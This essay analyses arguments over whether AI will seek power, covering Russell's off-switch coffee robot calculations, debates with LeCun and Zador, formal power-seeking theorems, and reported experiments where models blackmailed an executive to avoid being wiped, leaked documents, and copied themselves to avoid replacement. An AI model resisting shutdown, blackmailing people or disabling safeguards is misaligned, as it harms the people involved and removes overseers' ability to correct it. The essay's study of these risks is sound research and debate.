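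We can illustrate this with invented numbers and a gentler option, in which the robot disables its own off switch. Delivering the coffee scores 1, and there is a 0.10 chance that someone switches the robot off first. Disabling the switch takes effort, which lowers the score by 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver and scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so disabling is the better plan.

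People can make disabling less attractive. Let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off, c the cost of the effort, q the chance that the attempt fails or brings retaliation and so loses the coffee, and s a penalty that the designers attach to tampering. The expected scores are:

Leave the switch alone: 1 − p

Disable the switch: 1 − q − c − s

The robot does better by disabling the switch only if p is greater than q + c + s.

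| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.10, c = 0.01, no other obstacles | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a 0.30 chance of failure or retaliation | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| The same, with a safeguard penalty of 0.50 as well | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| The same obstacles, but p rises to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Hatred and ambition do not appear in either formula, so removing them doesn't change any number in the table. This refutes the step from "AI has no survival instinct" to "AI has no reason to protect itself". Russell did overstate one detail when he said that the robot would press the button however small the chance of shutdown. That is true only if pressing it doesn't lower the robot's payoff. If pressing it lowers the payoff by 0.01, a robot that faces a 0.005 chance of shutdown does better not to press it.

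In the last row, the robot's owners have found a serious fault and are on their way to turn it off. Retaliation and the safeguard were more than enough to protect the switch on an ordinary day, but they are not enough when the robot will almost certainly lose the coffee if it leaves the switch alone. A safeguard that subtracts points therefore has to subtract enough to protect the switch when people most need it.

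The example proves less than Russell's confidence suggests. It identifies the best plan in one invented environment, and the table shows that other numbers give the opposite answer. So self-protection can arise without an instinct, but the example doesn't establish how often it will. That depends on how many realistic environments and goals make gaining power the best plan, a question that later mathematical work on power-seeking addresses. Even an answer to that question would cover only ideal plans, while Power-Seeking is a claim about what trained systems will do. Developers train systems rather than calculating the best plan and installing it, and a trained robot might never consider its off switch, or might have a firm habit of leaving it alone.

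### The replies to Russell

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell. LeCun answered that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people can design super-intelligent machines yet give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He gave five reasons, none of which relies on the absence of a drive to dominate. Each reason, if correct, makes at least one of Carlsmith's premises less likely.

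1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. This is an objection to Power-Seeking, and it is correct for Russell's robot. It doesn't cover the time before delivery, or a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely. Its force depends on how much useful work has a natural end, as with Grace's player of timed chess.
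2. Only very stupid designers would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. This is an objection to Alignment Difficulty, and the safeguard terms correspond to s in the formula. But a penalty applies only to actions that the designers thought of. If they penalise tampering with the switch, and the robot can lock the kitchen door for the same 0.01, locking the door scores 0.99.
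3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected bad behaviour appears. This is an objection to both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, because people could correct their mistakes before these grew into a catastrophe. A difficulty is that the robot also loses the coffee if someone reassigns it to making tea, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown. LeCun needs a design that accepts correction, and he does not describe one here.
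4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people can attack it physically, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. This is an objection to Disempowerment. It works for as long as the machine depends on hardware that people can find and reach.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. This is also an objection to Disempowerment, but "always" is doing a lot of work. The defenders must be running in time and must themselves be aligned, and an attacker can specialise too.

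Zador's main objection was retaliation. He questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution, given that humans might fight back or build "protector robots". This is an objection to Power-Seeking and corresponds to q in the formula. Russell replied sarcastically that Zador was denying that 2 + 2 = 4 on the grounds that the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Russell was right about the model as he had defined it, but Zador was asking whether the real world resembles the model, which matters more for the size of the risk. Retaliation should deter weak systems, but it will deter a system less as that system gets better at avoiding detection, because q then falls.

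Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's example supports the argument he means to refute, because killing is only one way to keep control, and a robot that shielded its off switch would be seeking power in Carlsmith's sense.

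LeCun also objected to instrumental convergence itself. He wrote that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. In the coffee example, the strength of the instrumental goal is the difference between the two scores. With no other obstacles, the difference is only 0.09 when p is 0.10, but it rises to 0.94 when p is 0.95. So instrumental goals can be weak or strong depending on what is at stake. An orangutan that lives alone has little to gain by ruling other orangutans, so on instrumental grounds we would expect it not to try.

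The discussion then moved to whether people would build machines with the wrong objectives. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, thought it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people without teaching it that coffee isn't worth a life. Richard Mallah answered that there are too many such caveats to write down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell said people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that choose posts to maximise clicks.

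LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook must have had the wrong objective before. Facebook's engineers did give a powerful system a bad objective, which supports Alignment Difficulty. They also noticed and changed it, which is how LeCun expects people to avoid Disempowerment. But the system did not predict the change, so we can learn little from the episode about a system that could predict such a change and resist it.

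LeCun stated the disagreement most clearly in his last attempt to find common ground. He suggested everyone accepts that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought the remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally producing a system with a bad objective that people could not modify and enough power to threaten humanity's existence. That dispute is about Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking and Disempowerment, and no longer involves the survival instinct.

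He also argued that the discussion was premature because essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, he wrote, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. This objection to Possibility fairly described most AI at the time, but it is much less true of the agents of 2026. His point about training in advance still matters, because a system that learned its behaviour in training may not be pursuing the training objective at all. That is another reason not to treat Russell's robot as representative of real AI.

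Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, and Russell was not. If failure killed all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1% chance would amount to eight million expected deaths. Someone who accepts that risk in exchange for the benefits of AI is disputing what we should do about the six premises without denying any of them.

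In 2019 Bengio thought machines beyond human control were "not for tomorrow", though he wanted research on the problem to begin. By September 2026 he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has kept his conclusion, but he now puts more weight on how people should design AI and on what current systems cannot do. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* reports that he wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives we give them, subject to guardrails,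 the two most important being submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of his simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun calls these guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives". In 2019 he and Zador found it reassuring that AI had no instinct to survive, and he now wants designers to add instincts that make it safe. The two views are consistent, and the newer one develops the second of his replies to Russell. Guardrails are also a better answer than a penalty. If the coffee robot cannot choose a plan that involves tampering with its switch, it won't do so at any value of p. But designers still have to specify what counts as tampering. The rule about the knife is fairly easy to state, but submission and empathy are about as hard to define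 as the human values that Russell doubted anyone could write down in advance.

His second argument concerns Possibility. In December 2025 he said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that training ever larger language models will never lead to superintelligence. According to The Decoder's summary of his debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, he said that danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. But he doesn't think they are harmless. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". According to a description of French Tech Journal's May 2026 podcast *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*,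 he calls language models intrinsically unsafe. He seems to be worried about incompetence rather than misalignment.

LeCun expects better systems to come from another method. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in all domains. His company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict how an action will change the state of the world, so that a system can search for actions that lead to a desired result. This is close to Carlsmith's description of a system that plans using a model of the world. If LeCun's research succeeds, Possibility will become more likely, and real AI will more closely resemble Russell's robot, which chooses the best plan for a given objective. LeCun says that "we will still be their boss" because people will go on telling the machines what to work on. He is asserting that Disempowerment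 won't happen, but he gives no reason why a more capable system would keep taking orders.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents in which AI agents behaved unexpectedly, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated computing environments that should have contained them. He regards such incidents as entirely preventable, which is an objection to Disempowerment. But if his description is right, the agents caused harm while pursuing an assigned task, without any wish to dominate, which is the pattern Russell described in 2019.

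Later that month, LeCun said in Seoul that AI taking over the world is only science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That label alone would be a trope objection, but he also gave reasons that bear on the premises. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. The software exception is large, because Carlsmith counts hacking among the skills that confer power. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, without a superhuman system suddenly appearing, which would give people more time to prevent Disempowerment. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that further fine-tuning can undo this. A model that gives only safe answers might also still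 have taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, which the agents carried out through actions rather than answers.

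## What does an objection to instrumental convergence itself look like?

LeCun and Zador's 2019 essay doesn't mention instrumental convergence, but other critics have examined the thesis directly. They ask whether means-end reasoning leads a wide range of agents to seek power, and whether those agents would go far enough to disempower humanity.

### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom states the thesis in a single sentence with two halves. The first half is about what would help agents to reach their goals, and the second, which begins with "implying that", is about what agents are likely to pursue. Two philosophers, Thorstad and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, object to the word "implying". Thorstad treats the halves as separate claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, the claims are:

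1. Goal Realization: power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most of us pursue some money, few of us would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. So power can be useful for an agent's goals (Goal Realization) without the agent seeking it to a catastrophic degree (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Gallow makes a similar point about getting rich legally. Being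 a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail anyway.

Some proponents of instrumental convergence have told Gallow that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent than for him. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects small downsides is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because the risk of failure is also a reason not to try, and that risk falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever the agent wants.

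A better reply is that Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, and an AI system might not have them. The example therefore refutes the step from Goal Realization to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but it doesn't show that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. To support that claim, proponents need evidence about the values AI systems will have, which is the subject of Alignment Difficulty.

Even Goal Realization needs some clarification. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether the accounts philosophers have offered are good enough.

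### A theorem about two rooms

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), presented at a conference in 2021. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that the worry comes from treating machines as if they were human, and they try to derive power-seeking without doing that.

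One example is a tiny environment in which an agent starts in a corridor with three exits. The left exit leads to a room with two spots. The agent can stay in only one of them, and if it visits the other, it has to step back. The right exit leads to a room with two spots where the agent can stay in either. The third exit leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. Neither room leads back to the corridor.

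A reward function gives each state a number. Turner and colleagues take any set of numbers, consider every way of shuffling them among the states, and count how many shuffles make each choice optimal. They don't try to say which reward function is realistic. Suppose one shuffle makes the left room better than the right. If we swap the rewards in the two rooms, the right room becomes better, because the agent can do anything there that it could do on the left. Every shuffle that favours the left is therefore matched by one that favours the right, so at least as many shuffles favour the right room as the left.

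Suppose the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so that what matters is where it ends up. It can stay forever in four places: shutdown, one spot on the left and two on the right. When we shuffle the rewards, each of the four is equally likely to get the highest, so shutdown is the best choice in at most a quarter of the shuffles. The original paper guaranteed only that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Similarly, if there are n other places to stay, shutdown is best in at most 1/(n + 1) of the shuffles. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

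Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E averages over the possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for agents that care more about later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

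The proof doesn't mention hatred, fear or a survival instinct, so it answers the objection that its conclusion could only come from confusing machines with people. But "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that the proof covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. A footnote adds that counting shuffles treats them all alike, though some may be much more likely in practice. The paper also has no formal account yet of when agents that seek power would disempower others. It conjectures that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, but doesn't prove this.

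### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the theorem but disputes what it implies about catastrophe. He first argued this in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and he raises three objections in the 2026 paper.

He calls one of them premise shifting. If an AI system already had a goal that would disempower humanity, the theorem would help explain why people couldn't simply switch it off. This supports Disempowerment, but it doesn't show that the system would have such a goal. Gaining power in the theorem's sense doesn't show this either, because an agent also gains that kind of power by getting into a better position to save the whales.

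A defender can reply that Carlsmith counts resisting shutdown as a way of seeking power, so the theorem does bear on Power-Seeking. This is fair, but the premise requires systems to seek power over humans in ways that have large effects, and an agent could block its off switch and do nothing else.

Thorstad next objects that the threat may not be durable, meaning that people might easily fix it. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 996 states where the agent can stay, and the two rooms have four spots between them, the highest of these 1,000 rewards falls in Dreamland in 99.6% of shuffles. So most reward functions would now lead the agent to enter Dreamland, where it would be harmless.

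Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case the danger has an easy solution. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all very similar and would value them similarly. But then they can't rely on counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

I think the defenders should take the second option, because it costs them less than Thorstad suggests.

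Defenders of instrumental convergence can look at what the goal is about instead of counting states. An agent whose goal is to cure a disease makes no progress by counting sheep or by being switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. But this argument depends on the content of the goal and no longer relies on the theorem.

The last objection is that we can't predict how an actual agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both spots on the left at 2 and both spots on the right at 1. It will shut itself down. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the spots on the right, it will go right instead, and most other shuffles also lead it to avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, and the shuffled values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her.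 We could list many other crimes he might commit against her, and most ways of shuffling his values over these options would make him a criminal, but a longer list doesn't make him any more likely to have ended up with such values.

The best reply is that training leaves some goals open even if it rules out most shuffles. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026), which defends a version of instrumental convergence, describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They considered only goals that fit an agent's training, and argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, though training may favour some of the remaining goals over others.

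Alexander Turner, the theorem's first author, has also become wary of some conclusions people draw about AI risk. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says there isn't good evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He does worry about people turning them into agents and giving them large projects, which developers now do routinely.

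### What random desires would do

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what she is likely to choose. If she faces a single choice between two acts, we can't tell which she is likely to choose, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In more complicated decisions, he finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later.

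Sia is biased towards keeping her desires because doing so leaves her more outcomes to choose from. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them, in which case she knows she will choose a. Keeping them gets her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gets her a single third outcome. If the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three.

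Gallow finds that random desires don't give an AI a general bias towards survival or gathering resources. In one example, an AI called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so random desires make her more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

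The Russian roulette result depends heavily on how Gallow draws the desires. He assumes that how much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much she values any other, however similar. But an agent with an ordinary goal, such as wanting paperclips, will value most worlds with many paperclips, and it will rarely get there by shooting itself at the start. Clark's defence doesn't use random draws. He argues that any goal that takes time to achieve is less likely to be achieved if the agent is shut down too early. Clark concedes that this gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. The incentive may be very small. Gallow mentions an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources would just delay that delivery.

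Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both Gallow and Thorstad and finds some truth in the thesis. He compares positions by how likely an agent in each could make different outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it gives the agent all the same options and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and almost certain to if the extra options extend in every direction.

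Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had died. Gallow would object that Sia might care whether she is alive, in which case doing nothing and dying are different outcomes. So Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about how finely to describe outcomes. Tarsney's coarser description seems better for an agent with a goal in the outside world, while Gallow's allows for agents that care about their own existence or about how they achieve something.

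Gallow also objects that, under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to reach a more powerful position. But he admits that in real choices, one option rarely includes everything the other offers.

When neither option includes the other, we may need to know more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can choose between two kinds of control:

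| Kind of control | Agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless | Agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities. The agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, and the agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts both agents' choices. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem unless we assume more about the agents' goals.

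The instrumental convergence thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and a position close to absolute power is almost as good. Such an agent will be inclined to seek power unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. The thesis may predict little in a world of many rivals where even the strongest can't hope to get close to absolute power. So someone who expects AI abilities to rise gradually across many competing systems has more reason to doubt its predictions than someone who expects one system to pull far ahead.

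Tarsney also considers whether one agent having more power means that others have less. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. This partly fills the gap that Turner and colleagues left between seeking power and disempowering others. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

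### Goals that end

In a 2026 essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes what the argument for instrumental convergence assumes about goals. He opens with the scene in which an astronaut disconnects HAL 9000, then moves on to Skynet and the humanoid robot in *Ex Machina*, so a reader who stopped there might expect a trope objection. But he then explains instrumental convergence fairly, and says of the argument that "It requires no malice, no lust for power, no emotions at all".

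Like LeCun and Zador, Boudry traces the survival instinct to natural selection. He adds that animals' goals persist from one situation to the next, whereas software can have much narrower ones. A chess program that is about to deliver checkmate won't resist being switched off, because its goal covers only the current game, or even the current move. He says designers should always make an AI system's goals conditional and time-bounded, so that it pursues a task only while it is running and remains subject to further instructions. They might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero.

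Boudry's argument gives a reason to think that even an agent good at planning might not protect itself, which LeCun and Zador's essay did not. If the argument is right, Power-Seeking and Alignment Difficulty both become less likely.

Conditional goals are harder to specify than they sound. For example, a system might score 1 for finishing a report and have a 0.6 chance of finishing it. If shutdown scores 0, the system has a reason to resist. If the designers raise the shutdown score to 1 to remove that reason, the system does better by getting itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving, than by working on the report. Only a score of 0.6 makes it indifferent, and the right score changes as the chance of finishing changes. The rule against resistance has the same weakness as the coffee robot's safeguard penalty, because it works only for kinds of resistance that the designers can recognise.

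Also, developers train today's most capable systems and hope that the right goals result, rather than writing goals in directly. In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner said he thought it was risky to train powerful systems for a very long time to pursue specific outcomes in many different circumstances, because a system trained to act as an agent may well become one, with aims that reach far beyond any single task. He added that this wouldn't obviously lead to doom by default. Boudry says it would be foolish to design an AI that resists its own makers. Most proponents would agree, but they worry that developers will produce one by accident.

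### An objection to a different premise

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mainly criticize the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI from two premises: (1) superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and (2) any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that the argument works only if the word means something different in each.

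According to one objection, a machine would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. A foot soldier uses instrumental intelligence to find good ways to carry out an order, while a general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine with general intelligence could similarly ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

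Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, far stronger Go program. Proponents of instrumental convergence expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To realise either, it has to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no reason to expect a program that can reflect on its goals to keep a terrible one, and they argue that a program that can't think beyond the game isn't much of a threat.

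In Carlsmith's version of the argument, this is mainly an objection to Alignment Difficulty. If very capable systems tended to correct their own bad goals, developers would have less to fear from getting those goals wrong.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go program could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, just as it could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. The program may correctly reject the idea if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", or accept it and not care if "bad" means "causes suffering".

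Häggström argues that reflection wouldn't usually change the program's final goal either, because an agent would use its present goal to judge whether another would be better. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would ask whether switching to protecting ecosystems would produce more paperclips, and the answer is usually no. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the agent switched, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The agent would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

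One can challenge this reply's inference that a rational agent will keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result gives Häggström some support here, but it shows only a bias in certain decisions.

Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three controversial claims in moral philosophy were all true in a strong enough form: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. He is sceptical but gives the combination some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk without reducing it to zero. Even if all three claims were true, we might not be safe, because a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the best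 outcome, as Müller and Cannon accept.

### What these critics have in common

These critics all let readers check what they are denying. Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney quote Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence, Müller and Cannon quote his statement of the orthogonality thesis, and Boudry restates the argument in terms its defenders could accept. Each identifies a step that fails or needs more support, so a defender knows which step to address.

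These critics also say what would follow if they were right. Thorstad thinks proponents would need more substantial assumptions about how AI systems learn and what they learn from, and that governments should want a stronger argument before giving this risk so much attention. Gallow wants careful empirical work on what desires, if any, AI systems are likely to have. Müller and Cannon think the main danger would be highly capable tools that people design or use badly. Boudry would still probably ban AI systems that copy themselves, because natural selection among the copies could produce the drive for self-preservation that he doesn't expect from designed systems.

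## Is "the model is acting out science fiction" a real objection?

Critics often make two similar-sounding remarks together: that an AI researcher has watched too many films, and that a model misbehaved in a safety test because it was trained on too many stories about evil computers. These need different answers because the first is about the researcher and the second is about the model.

The remark about the researcher may well be true, but it doesn't change how likely any of Carlsmith's six premises are, because their truth doesn't depend on how anyone came to believe them. The remark about the model concerns the evidence for Power-Seeking, and researchers can test it by changing what a model reads.

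The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* makes both kinds of objection. It suggests that AI companies spread frightening stories because these make their products look powerful. It also goes through transcripts of safety tests to see what the researchers had told the models to do, and only this part bears on whether AI systems seek power.

### The blackmail experiment

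Much of the dispute is about an experiment that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in June 2025. According to VentureBeat, the researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of simulated businesses and let them act without human approval. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that the company will wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. Claude wrote to Johnson that it would send the board details of the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

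Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage cut the rate from 96% to 37%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. The researchers said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

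These rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers designed the original test, run on Claude Opus 4, to leave the model only two real options: accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. An employee with a grievance usually has other options, such as complaining to a manager or looking for another job.

### Improvisation or means-end reasoning?

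Maarten Boudry, who argued that AI goals can be conditional and time-bounded, doesn't find the result alarming. In his Human Progress essay he explains Claude's message as "narrative continuation", meaning that the model was given a plot about office intrigue and continued it with what schemers do in such plots. He complains that every detail of the prompt pointed towards blackmail, and that colleagues in the scenario mourned the system, which they called Alex, like a friend about to die. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce rogue-AI text "just as it would produce romance-consistent text if placed in a romance novel".

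The Quanta Magazine essay gives a similar explanation of two other tests. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and told him it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold this as proof that AI can manipulate people. The model did make up the impairment by itself, but the researchers had told it to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track.

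Geoffrey Hinton described the other test in a lecture in July 2025. A chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and Hinton concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The essay traces the story to an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and added that "Nothing else matters". A company email then described the coming replacement, which had other aims, and how the chatbot might copy itself.

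The fact that people supplied the goal doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about what follows from a goal, whoever chose it. The instruction "Nothing else matters" is a bigger problem, because it rules out values like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. So the test shows what a model may do when told to be single-minded, but not that training produces single-minded systems, which is what critics such as Thorstad doubt.

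When the essay's writer asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals we gave it. This is a better claim than the one in his lecture, because it treats survival as a means. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't work like this, and that someone you send for coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. Her reply is a premise objection to Power-Seeking, similar to Thorstad's. But the person fetching coffee has other values and rarely risks being destroyed on the errand, so the comparison doesn't settle what an AI system would do.

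The essay also draws on the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks an AI would need something like a living body, which must keep maintaining its parts or they fall apart, to care about its survival. On this view, self-preservation has to come before other goals and can't be a subgoal of them. Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Hinton's answer, like the replies to Searle, is about behaviour.

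We can't tell who is right about the blackmail from the models' own explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, quotes a model that said its goal was to serve American interests and reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". That is the instrumental convergence argument almost word for word, but a computer in a novel would give the same reason.

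Variations on the experiment are more informative, but they support different conclusions. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have the same goals. Blackmail then does little to advance those goals, so the result fits a familiar plot, or a wish to survive for its own sake, better than it fits reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Some of these models did write, however, that they distrusted the replacement. On the other hand, when the models' goals conflicted with the company's and nobody threatened to replace them, all 16 leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. Claude also resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it thought it was being tested. This counts against the idea that Claude was knowingly playing a part, though it could still have been following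 a familiar plot that it believed was real.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

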